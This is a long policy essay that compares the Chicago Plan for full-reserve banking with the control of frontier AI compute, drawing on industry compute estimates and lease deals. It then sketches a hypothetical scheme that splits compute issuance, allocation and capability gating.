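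Much of this disagreement arises because the analyses consider different reforms. Bacchetta's calculation includes neither debt cancellation nor a large tax cut, and he also argues that a closed-economy model fits Switzerland poorly. The main cost he identifies would shrink under Kumhof's latest version, in which public money pays interest.

The promised payments to the public were uncertain too. Assenmacher and Brand calculated that the central bank could hand out about CHF 300 billion over ten years if the demand for money grew by 3 per cent a year. If demand returned to its 2007 level, the bank could hand out nothing and would have to sell foreign assets. Thomas Jordan, then the central bank's chairman, argued in *Why sovereign money would hurt Switzerland* (2018) that even successful payments would make the country no richer. He explained that the bank normally buys assets with new money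 and distributes part of the income from them. If it gave the money away, it would lose that income.

Jordan also objected that loans would become more expensive and that the central bank would be drawn into choosing borrowers. The second objection arose partly from the amendment's wording, which made the bank responsible for ensuring the supply of credit. A version closer to Simons's proposal could have left that clause out.

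By the time of the vote, Swiss banks already held reserves worth about 85 per cent of residents' sight deposits in francs, up from less than 4 per cent in 2007, because the central bank had created so many francs to buy foreign currency. Over the same decade, their mortgage lending grew from CHF 684 billion to CHF 1,008 billion, so plentiful reserves did not prevent mortgage growth. But this did not test the Chicago Plan, because banks could still create deposits when they made loans.

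### A bank that would not lend

TNB USA, an American company known as The Narrow Bank, tried to set up a deposit bank much like the one Simons described. It planned to take deposits from large institutions, keep the money in an account at the Federal Reserve and pass on most of the interest. It would make no loans. Its chief executive, James McAndrews, had been research director at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

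The company applied for an account at the New York Fed in 2017 and sued in August 2018, still without a decision. In March 2019 the Federal Reserve Board asked for comments on paying a lower interest rate to banks of this kind. The Board was concerned that these banks might draw funds away from ordinary banks, force the Federal Reserve to hold more assets, and attract a sudden inflow of money during a panic. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2020 because the New York Fed had not yet ruled on the application.

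The Board's concern about panics resembles the Swiss critics' point about savings deposits. The concern applies when safe banks operate alongside lenders whose creditors can demand their money at short notice. Under the full Chicago Plan, lenders would have no such creditors, so the objection is to partial adoption. Any country that introduced the reform gradually would still go through a period of partial adoption.

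### Stablecoin reserves

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, applies a rule similar to 100 per cent reserves to payment stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem for a fixed amount of money. An issuer must hold at least $1 of approved assets for every $1 of coins. It cannot use the reserves to make business loans or mortgages, and it cannot pay interest to holders. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest.

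The approved assets include cash and balances at the Federal Reserve, which would satisfy Simons. They also include bank deposits, Treasury securities that mature within 93 days, certain overnight loans secured by Treasury debt, and money market funds that hold such assets.

The difference affects the quantity of money. Suppose a customer pays $100 from a bank account for $100 of stablecoins, and the issuer uses the $100 to buy a Treasury bill. The seller of the bill now has $100 in the bank and the customer has $100 in coins, so the economy has $200 in spendable claims, up from $100. If the issuer had to keep the money at the Federal Reserve, the customer's bank deposit would disappear when the issuer created the coins, and the total would stay at $100.

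Reserves held as bank deposits carry the risk that Simons wanted to remove. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of the roughly $40 billion in reserves behind USDC, a large stablecoin. USDC fell below 90 cents, then recovered after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits. The Act requires regulators to write rules on spreading reserves across institutions, which could reduce this risk. But it still lets ordinary banks create money by lending, so at most it applies the deposit half of the Chicago Plan to one new kind of money.

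### What deposits and loans gain from sharing a bank

The main theoretical objection is that banks do something useful by funding long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out the standard version of this argument in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), and Diamond later illustrated it with numbers like these.

Suppose 100 savers have $1 each. Each can invest it in a project that pays $2 after two years, or returns $1 if stopped after one. A quarter of the savers will need their money after a year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Savers who invest alone get $1 if they need the money after a year and $2 if they can wait.

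A bank can offer them insurance by promising $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after a year. If 25 people do so, the bank pays out $32, and the remaining $68 grows to $136, or about $1.81 for each of the other 75. Savers who dislike risk prefer this deal. But if all 100 ask for their money after one year, the bank owes $128 and has only $100. It runs out after paying 78 people, so anyone who expects a run has good reason to join it.

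Neil Wallace's *Narrow Banking Meets the Diamond–Dybvig Model* (1996) applies this model to the kind of deposit bank the Chicago Plan proposed. A bank that must be able to pay everyone after one year can promise no more than $1, which savers could get without a bank. In this model, full backing prevents runs by removing the benefit of having a bank.

Shares offer a way round Wallace's result. The economist John Cochrane has argued for funding risky investments with shares or long-term debt, and for backing deposits with short-term government debt. According to Niepelt's *Narrow Banking Proposals*, he thinks modern markets make this practical because people can quickly sell risky assets when they need to make a payment.

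In the example, the 100 savers could instead own shares in the project, which would pay a dividend of 32 cents a share after one year. The 25 people who need cash would sell their shares to the other 75, who would have $24 in dividends to spend, so each share would sell for 96 cents. The sellers would end up with $1.28 each and the buyers with about $1.81, the same as at the bank, but no one could start a run because no one could demand repayment. Charles Jacklin proved this equivalence in 1987. He also showed that deposits can do better than shares when people want to spend some money in both years, so the result is an answer to Wallace only under Diamond and Dybvig's original assumptions.

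Kumhof replies that savers want liquid assets and borrowers want long loans, but that private banks aren't needed to turn liquid savings into long loans. Under his plan, savers hold government money while the treasury provides lenders with long-term funds. This moves the mismatch between liquid savings and long loans to the government, which cannot suffer a run because it does not have to redeem its money for anything else. If everyone tried to spend at once, the likely result would be rising prices rather than failing banks.

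*Banks as Liquidity Providers* (2002), by Anil Kashyap, Raghuram Rajan and Jeremy Stein, gives another reason to combine deposit-taking and lending. Many firms have credit lines that let them borrow whenever they choose, so a bank needs spare cash for these firms as well as for depositors. If each group might suddenly want $10 million, two separate companies would need $20 million in cash between them. One bank could manage with less if the two groups rarely want cash at the same time. The economists found that US banks with a larger share of demand deposits also had more unused credit lines.

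Neither Kumhof nor Cochrane fully answers this objection. A trust could sell assets to meet a sudden demand, but it might get poor prices in a crisis. To avoid that, it would have to keep its own idle cash and charge borrowers for it. Kashyap and colleagues give good evidence that combining deposit-taking and lending in one bank saves money, but they do not show that the saving exceeds the cost of bank runs and rescues.

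### Would borrowers go short of credit?

The economist Ann Pettifor thinks the plan would leave the economy with too little credit. In an article quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Why Banks Must Be Allowed to Create Money*, she argues that saving results from lending, because loans pay for the activity that creates incomes. She expects that if lenders had to wait for savings, interest rates would rise and wealthy savers would gain power over everyone else.

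Part of this objection is wrong, because the money a trust lends can be lent again. The borrower spends it, and whoever receives it can then buy trust shares, so the same $1,000 can fund many loans over time. It is fair to ask whether people would buy enough shares, and at what price.

Assenmacher and Brand estimated how much Swiss mortgage lending would fall if banks eventually repaid the central bank's transitional loan by cutting mortgages. It would fall by 8 per cent starting from the banks' 2017 balance sheets, and by a third starting from 2007, when banks had few reserves. These figures are closer to worst cases than forecasts, since banks could also attract savings deposits or sell bonds. But those funds cost more than sight deposits, which is why Jordan expected borrowers to pay more.

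Kumhof accepts that losing cheap deposits would push lending rates up. But in his model, lower public debt reduces interest rates in general and lower private debt makes borrowers safer, so borrowers pay less overall. This result depends on the treasury lending to banks and the government cancelling most existing debt. A country that adopted only Simons's shareholder-funded trusts would lose the cheap deposits and get neither benefit.

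Equity might cost less than bankers fear. If $100 of loans loses $5, shareholders lose half their money in a bank with $10 of equity but only a twentieth in a lender funded entirely by shares, so they should accept a lower return on the lender's shares. Cochrane adds that investors who want debt could still have it, because other companies could hold the lender's shares and issue debt against them. If one of those companies failed, its creditors would take over its shares and the lender could carry on. But people cannot spend shares as they spend deposits, so even safer shares would be a more expensive source of funds than deposits.

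Research on central bank digital currency, electronic money that the public could hold directly at the central bank, gives both sides some support. *A Macroeconomic Model of Central Bank Digital Currency* (Paul, Ulate and Wu, 2024) finds that such a currency would reduce bank lending but still leave people better off, because banks would have to offer depositors better rates. *On the Equivalence of Private and Public Money* (Brunnermeier and Niepelt, 2019) finds that it need not cause a credit crunch if the central bank passes the funds back to the banks. Under either the digital currency or the Chicago Plan, then, the most direct way for a government to protect the supply of credit is to become a large lender to the banks. Simons's equity-funded trusts were designed to avoid that role for government.

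### What has been tried

Governments and companies have tried parts of the plan. The Bank Charter Act of 1844, Simons's starting point, required the Bank of England to back additional banknotes fully, mainly with gold. The British government had to suspend this requirement in the crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866. Investment funds have lent their shareholders' money for generations, but always alongside banks that create deposits. No modern economy has required full reserves for all its spendable money while also making lenders depend on shareholders for funds, so nobody has directly measured how the complete separation affects credit, growth or financial crises.

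## Who controls frontier compute today, and who decides what it is used for?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop ChatGPT and Claude, lease almost all the chips they use, often from companies with competing AI products.

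Under a chip lease, one party owns the chips and another chooses what to run on them, so part of the separation already exists. How much the lease limits either party depends on its terms.

### From chip designer to model developer

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and sell them to other companies. Google develops its own chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Nvidia's top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. Google held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

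The large owners use some chips for their own products, assign some to their AI labs and lease out others. Specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda buy chips mainly to lease them.

The table shows how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The unit is one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by comparing how many simple operations each can perform per second.

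| Developer | Median estimate (million H100s) | 90% range | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Leases from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Leases from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Parent company |

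OpenAI's total was only 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute then operating worldwide, and all five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest does more ordinary work, such as recommending posts and advertisements, which takes up roughly half of Meta's working chips. Many of these chips could also train or run frontier models, so a body that monitored only the leading developers would miss a large stock of usable hardware.

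The company that leases chips to a developer may have borrowed the money to buy them. Forkast describes one arrangement in which a company set up for a single transaction buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Its lenders rely on Broadcom's credit rating rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic also has a $10 billion agreement with Volta, a startup that was seven months old when Hsiao (2026) reported the deal in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*. A $1.3 billion letter of credit from J.P. Morgan moves some of the deal's risk from Volta to established financial institutions.

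Suppliers also provide finance. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. These suppliers may lose money if a developer cannot pay, but there is no sign that they choose what the chips run.

### Google holds every stage

Google designs chips, owns data centres, runs a cloud business and develops the Gemini models at its DeepMind lab. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned chips equivalent to 5.0 million H100s at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. Google's chief financial officer said the cloud business used about half of the company's AI compute.

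Google does not publish DeepMind's share. Epoch AI has to estimate it in two parts, because the cloud business leases chips to outsiders but also sells access to DeepMind's models:

DeepMind's share = (cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud) + (remaining share × DeepMind's part of the remainder)

= (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

The table's figure of about 1.6 million H100s is 46 per cent of 3.4 million. The figures of 35 and 57 per cent are largely informed guesses, and DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

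Google can therefore divide one stock of chips among Gemini, its other products and outside customers, including Anthropic. It can move its own chips between these uses without a supplier's permission, although its commitments to cloud customers limit what it can move. Although Google is the largest owner of AI compute, it has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells, from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026.

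### Anthropic and OpenAI lease from many suppliers

Anthropic disclosed its main supply contracts on 26 October 2026 in an S-1, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, gives these amounts:

| Supplier | Commitment | Reported term |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft | At least $269.4 billion of cloud services | Ten years |
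| Broadcom | $161 billion of leased equipment | Five years |
| Further TPU capacity | Up to $150 billion | Spending starts in 2028 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, with early exit possible |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Not given |
| AMD | More than $20 billion, which could roughly double | Not given |

These sums come to about $807 billion if Anthropic spends each listed amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also puts the total at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini counts between $542 billion and $567 billion. The totals probably differ because they include different leases and options. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, and its compute costs were $5.6 billion.

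Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". These companies supply Anthropic, compete with it, invest in it and buy its models. They may also learn about its plans from the capacity it orders.

To reduce this dependence, Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners obtain the land, power and buildings, manage the data centres, and lease the compute to Anthropic. Anthropic expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, before interest. It will have more control over these sites than over an ordinary cloud service, but it will not own them.

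OpenAI has made similarly large commitments. *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) estimates them at about $750 billion by September 2026. OpenAI reportedly prefers long-term contracts, which keep the same chips available to it for several years. The power capacity of the data centres it uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

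### SpaceX became a landlord

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began by building most of its own capacity. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since acquired it, and the lab is now called SpaceXAI. SpaceX owns two large sites near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. By mid-2026 they held the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s.

In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings on the deal, which soon grew. In June, SpaceX reported a fee of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs across both sites. After the first three months, either company could give 90 days' notice to cancel. By October, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity,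 which was due in December. Either company can now cancel one of the two agreements only after January 2027 and the other only after March, again with 90 days' notice.

Musk said SpaceX had asked for the lease to be short. In a post quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he promised Anthropic a reasonable way out but added that SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight". SpaceX also told the US financial regulator that if the agreements ended, it could easily lease the chips to other customers or use them for its own models.

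Ending the lease would be costly for both companies. Anthropic provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about $5.0 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to *Our latest work* (Epoch AI, 2026). If the two companies' accounts are comparable, about half of that spending went to a supplier that will soon be able to end the lease at 90 days' notice.

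SpaceX also leases capacity to Google and, for $150 million a month, to the startup Reflection AI. It still trains its own model, Grok, at its Colossus 2 data centre, so it has to decide how much compute to keep and how much to lease to competing developers.

### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development, including training, and inference for its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The company spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute that year, or about $8 billion on each.

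R&D had a larger share of OpenAI's cloud bill in 2024, about $5 billion out of $6.8 billion. But Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the R&D spending went to the final training runs that produced released models. OpenAI spent the rest on work such as experiments, basic research and generating training data. A rule that covered only final training runs would have applied to about 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. These figures are old for such a fast-growing company, but Epoch AI has found a similar pattern at other labs.

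According to more recent figures from Anthropic, its compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

None of these breakdowns has a separate line for internal deployment. When a developer's own model writes code for its researchers, the chips are running inference, but the company would probably count the cost as R&D. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the accounts how much compute trains new models and how much runs existing ones inside the company. The difference matters for a capability gate, because a test before public release would come too late to cover internal use.

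Anthropic had to choose between uses of its compute in early 2026. It had planned for tenfold growth over the year, but revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked the resulting shortage to the usage limits that had frustrated customers, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Yet Anthropic used most of its compute for R&D over the half-year. Some research chips may have been unsuitable for serving customers. Anthropic presumably could have moved others, but it limited customers' usage and leased more chips instead.

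### Who can move capacity from one use to another?

| Developer | Who usually chooses the use? | What can limit the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google | Commitments to cloud customers |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Leases to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, for capacity it controls directly | Capacity that cloud companies operate, and suppliers' rights to end or not renew leases |
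| OpenAI | OpenAI, for capacity it controls directly | The size and length of its leases |

Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different chips across its suppliers' clouds, including Trainium chips, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic can therefore move work without buying new hardware, which weakens any one supplier's position. If Amazon refused to provide more chips, Anthropic could try to move some work to Google or SpaceX, but in a general shortage those companies might have none to spare.

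A developer has less control over compute when a cloud company sells access to the developer's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own customers, and serving those customers probably used about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for these chips but may be unable to move them to research.

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own chips. The compute it uses for this may equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Since April 2026, Microsoft has not had to share the revenue with OpenAI. In this part of the market, the owner of the chips also controls at least some deployment of a model another company developed.

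The developer's investors have less control over these decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure in which a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the general votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, as investment corporations would have done under Simons's proposal. But these partners can also have influence as suppliers, even without votes.

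### Can a supplier cut off a harmful use?

Before leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Musk spent time with the company's senior staff to learn how they tried to make Claude "good for humanity". In posts quoted by Willison, he wrote that he was impressed and would supply compute to AI companies that took the right steps. Musk was choosing a customer partly by how it was likely to use the chips, much as a lender chooses a borrower.

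Musk also said SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release did not include this condition, so it may not be a term of the contract. SpaceX had not used any such right by the time Anthropic described the larger agreement in October. From early 2027, SpaceX can end the agreements by giving notice, without having to show harm.

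Cloud companies have restricted other customers' access to a service because of how they used it. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. This is good evidence that a supplier can enforce limits on use, but also that it may need outsiders to discover a violation. No compute supplier appears to have cut off a leading AI developer for a similar reason.

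A supplier that did so would take away the chips but not the model. SpaceX's filing says the customer keeps its AI models and data, according to a passage quoted by AIChief. Anthropic would need other hardware to run Claude at the same scale but would not have to train it again.

### How far are the two powers joined?

According to Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of 3.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and their parent companies owned nearly all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic used the equivalent of 2.9 million, nearly all leased. For slightly more than half of this compute, then, the same company owned the chips and decided what they were used for, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the true share could be below half.

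A supplier of leased compute gives up more control the longer it commits itself. One bound for ten years has given up much more than one that can leave at 90 days' notice. Simons's test was how quickly a funder can get its money back. By that test, the SpaceX agreements will soon resemble short-term loans more than share capital, so Anthropic has to plan for losing the chips even though it can choose how to use them.

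Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all have their own AI products, which gives them a reason to keep scarce chips from competitors. This is one concern behind proposals to split such companies. Simons's deposit companies would not have had a similar conflict of interest, because they would have had no borrowers to favour. CoreWeave and Lambda are closer to pure suppliers, but they also choose their customers for profit.

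No company in the chain sets the total supply of compute. Chip designers, cloud companies and lenders all respond to the orders they expect from developers. When Anthropic commits $161 billion to leased equipment, it gains the use of existing chips and also gives Broadcom a reason to have more made. A developer that owns almost no hardware can therefore increase the supply of compute and decide how to use the added capacity.

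## What would a Chicago Plan for compute look like?

Nobody sets the total supply of frontier compute today, so a Chicago Plan for compute would first have to create a body that does. The hypothetical design below matches each of Simons's institutions to its nearest equivalent in the AI industry. No one seems to have proposed the whole arrangement, although several published schemes include parts of it.

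### A unit of compute

An issuer of compute would first have to define what it issues. Chips that sit idle for a day lose that day's work for good, so the unit has to be capacity over a period of time. Suppose one unit is the use of 10,000 H100s, or chips of equal power, for three months. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that speed:

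10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

One unit would therefore be enough to train a model past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX a regular fee of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would cost $115 million for three months, or roughly $100 million a unit, rounded down.

### Issuer, operators and allocators

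The compute issuer decides how many units exist each quarter, say 100. That is a million H100s, about as many as Meta's AI lab used at the end of 2025. The issuer can license the use of the chips without owning them, so that a data centre may run frontier work only for unit holders.

The issuer sells the units by auction. If it instead picked the most deserving applicants, it would control both the number of units and their use, the two powers the plan is meant to separate. It could still limit how many units one bidder may hold in an auction system, much as Simons wanted to cap the size of investment corporations.

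The nearest published proposal for such an issuer is Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues (2026) in which countries agree to cap their production of robots and compute. As *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains, governments would auction permits to build either one, let buyers trade them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". That revenue corresponds to the government's income from issuing money.

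Plan A's cap is loose. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, it would let production quadruple every year and set the US limit in 2032 at 5 billion H100-equivalents. That is about 800 times what the five leading developers combined used at the end of 2025. The same growth rule would take the issuer from 100 units a quarter to 400 within a year.

Data-centre operators would do the job of Simons's deposit banks. They would keep the chips, record how many units each customer has used, and charge a fee. The equivalent of 100 per cent reserves would be a ban on overbooking. An operator that had chips for 50 units but promised 60, hoping that some customers would not use theirs, would be like an ordinary bank, which can repay its depositors only if few of them withdraw at once. Operators also could not develop their own models, so Google could not be an operator in its present form.

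Allocators take the place of the investment trusts. They raise money by selling shares, buy units at the auction and assign them to developers in return for a fee or part of the model's revenue. An allocator with 40 units can promise developers no more than 40, even if it expects to buy another next quarter.

This restriction makes it harder for a developer to be sure of having chips for next year's model. The issuer could help by selling some units that last for several years, and financial contracts might help too. Gupta reports in *AI compute has a governance problem* that three regulated exchanges, including CME Group, have announced competing compute products. A contract that pays cash when compute becomes more expensive would comply with the rule because it promises no chips, but a contract to deliver units the seller does not have would break it. Such a delivery contract would be the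 closest thing in this design to a near-money.

| Chicago Plan | Compute design | Decides | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary authority | Compute issuer | How many units exist | Choose their uses |
| Deposit bank | Data-centre operator | Which machines do the work | Promise more than its chips can supply, or build its own models |
| Investment trust | Allocator | Which developers and uses receive units | Assign units it does not hold |
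| Trust's shareholders | Allocator's shareholders | Whether to fund the allocator | Demand their money back |
| Borrower | Developer | How to build and run its models | Switch units to another use without the allocator's consent |
| None | Capability gate | Whether a developer may train a model further, release it or use it | Choose among the uses that pass |

Writers on compute governance tend to divide these powers differently. Sastry and colleagues distinguish visibility, allocation and enforcement. Their "allocation" covers both how much compute goes into AI and who gets it, decisions that a Chicago Plan would give to separate bodies.

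Intermediaries would probably appear as well. In *Economic Policy for a Free Society*, Simons expected various agencies to bring would-be borrowers and lenders together. A compute broker could similarly match a developer with an allocator without holding a unit itself.

### Paying for the units

Each of the three ways of funding credit has a compute version. Take an allocator that buys 40 units for $4 billion.

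Under the strict version, the allocator's shareholders provide the whole $4 billion. The second version adds fixed-term debt. Shareholders might provide $1 billion and bondholders $3 billion, and the allocator would have to repay the $3 billion whatever happened to the models.

The third version replaces treasury credit with credit from the issuer. The allocator receives its units now and pays for most of them later. In Benes and Kumhof's 2012 model, the government supplied $71 of every $80 lent. In the same proportions, shareholders would provide $450 million and the issuer would lend the other $3.55 billion. More allocators could then afford to bid, but the issuer would become their largest creditor and could offer easier terms to those whose plans it liked.

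Broadcom, Google and Amazon may already help finance Anthropic's purchases from them, so credit from the supplier would not be new to the industry. Unlike these suppliers, the creditor would also set the total supply.

Compute also introduces a risk that money does not, because a chip owner can demand the chips back, while a lender can demand only money. If operators could take back capacity at 90 days' notice, as SpaceX will be able to do with Anthropic, patient shareholders would not give a developer much security. So the sale of a unit would have to be final until the unit expired.

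### Moving 20 units to a training run

Suppose the issuer releases 100 units for the quarter. Allocator A buys 40, Allocator B buys 35 and Allocator C buys 25. A developer has 30 of A's units, all serving customers, and wants to move 20 of them to a new training run of about 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

A developer that owned its chips could make this change on its own, provided it kept its promises to customers. A developer that leases chips today often can too. In a filing quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and it decides how much goes to paying customers, internal work and building new models. Anthropic also warns in the filing that leased equipment may be poorly suited to its needs, but this practical limit doesn't give the chips' owner a say in how the compute is divided.

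In the constructed design, the developer needs the allocator's consent because the allocator assigns units to a use as well as to a company:

| Whose consent does the developer need? | It owns the chips | It leases them, as now | It gets units from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own management | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customers with guaranteed service | If the move would break a contract | If the move would break a contract | If the move would break a contract |
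| Chip owner or operator | No separate owner | Usually no | No, but the operator records the change |
| Allocator | None exists | None exists | Yes |
| Issuer | None exists | None exists | No, because the total is still 100 |

Allocator A might well hesitate. Serving customers brings in steady revenue, while a training run might produce nothing. Suppose A agrees in return for a share of the new model's revenue instead of its usual fee. The run then fails, and A recovers none of the $2 billion it paid for the 20 units. If A's other 20 units just earn back their cost, the loss falls as follows:

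| How A paid for its 40 units | Shareholders lose | Bondholders lose | The public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | $2 billion | – | – |
| Shares and bonds | $1 billion | $1 billion | – |
| Shares and issuer credit | $450 million | – | $1.55 billion |

A survives only in the first case. In the other two, the failed run uses up all of A's shareholders' money, and someone who had no part in the decision pays the rest. This is a good argument for the strict version, at least if its purpose is to make those who choose how compute is used bear the losses from bad choices.

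If the developer owned the chips, its investors and creditors would bear the loss. If it leased them, it would still owe the rent, and the chip owner would lose money only if the developer couldn't pay. Customers would lose 20 units of service either way, even if the run succeeded.

### A limit on quantity is not a safety test

Nobody in this example has asked whether the new model would be dangerous. The issuer sees that the total is still 100 units after the move, the operator sees that training has replaced customer service, and Allocator A asks whether the model will make money.

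The move can still change how fast AI advances. Suppose developers had been using 60 of the 100 units to serve customers and 40 for capability research, and then swapped the two amounts. In the main scenario of Gan's model, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it receives. Going from 40 units to 60 would therefore speed it up by about 22 per cent (√1.5 ≈ 1.22) without adding any chips.

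Gan's simulations also show that reallocating a lab's compute can reduce risk even when total compute follows the same path. The simulated lab starts by giving 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. These percentages depend on assumed risks, so they are not forecasts, but they show that a body controlling only total compute could miss a large effect.

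Shareholder funding does not fill the gap. A's shareholders lose money when a run fails, but if the run succeeds and the model then helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the shareholders may profit while others bear the damage. Liability law could shift some of that cost to them, but normally no more than the value of their shares.

Competition among allocators makes the problem worse. If A refused the run because it seemed dangerous, the developer could go to B or C, since either holds at least 20 units. Suppose each allocator would refuse a dangerous run 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three would refuse only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), so the developer would find compute in almost half of cases. Simons wanted lenders to compete so that no single lender could shut out a borrower, but shutting out the developer of a dangerous model may be necessary.

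Under the Chicago Plan, an investment trust could lend to a boiler maker and leave boiler safety to other laws. There is no comparable body of mandatory safety law for the most capable AI models, at least in the United States. A compute version of the plan therefore needs a third decision-maker, besides the issuer and the allocators, to operate the capability gate.

### Adding the gate

Before the 20-unit run, the new model would not exist yet, so the gatekeeper could examine only the developer's safeguards, plans and previous model. It could then test intermediate versions during training, and the finished model before the developer used it internally or sold access to it. The operator would hold back the remaining units until the model passed each stage.

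Compute could help determine which runs to examine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone, because it has limited power to predict risk and does not reflect how people distribute and adopt a model. The report recommends using it, if at all, as an easy first filter for finding companies that deserve closer attention. Under this design, an operator could notify the gate whenever a run is expected to use more than a set number of units.

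The gate would also give allocators a financial reason to care about safety. If the gate stopped the run halfway, A could reassign the 10 unused units but would lose the $1 billion it paid for the 10 already used. So before agreeing to the run, A would want to know whether the model was likely to pass.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes tying compute more closely to the gate. Only developers who submitted to oversight would be allowed to train potentially risky frontier models, and the difficulty of getting chips would discourage secret runs. Belfield notes that 10²⁶ operations had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, so a run of 20 units would easily qualify. Tying compute to oversight gives developers a strong incentive to cooperate, but it also makes access to compute depend on a safety decision. The design above keeps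 the initial sale of units separate from that decision and holds units back only when a run reaches the gate.

An issuer is still needed alongside a gate, to limit the quantity of compute. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes Tom Davidson, who worries about letting compute accumulate while an agreement holds back AI capabilities. If the agreement collapsed, developers could use those chips to race ahead much faster than if there had never been an agreement. The reviewer is less sure, because researchers would also have had more time to learn how to make AI safe. But if Davidson is right, a gate is more dangerous without a limit on quantity, because more compute can build up behind it.

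Governments could also directly regulate how companies divide their compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that they could require companies to use a set percentage for external customers and another for safety research, and leave the rest for capability research. A customer minimum of half would block the move in the example, which leaves only 10 of the developer's 30 units serving customers. Such a rule could require large changes from existing companies. According to Gan, at least 73 per cent of one lab's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers.

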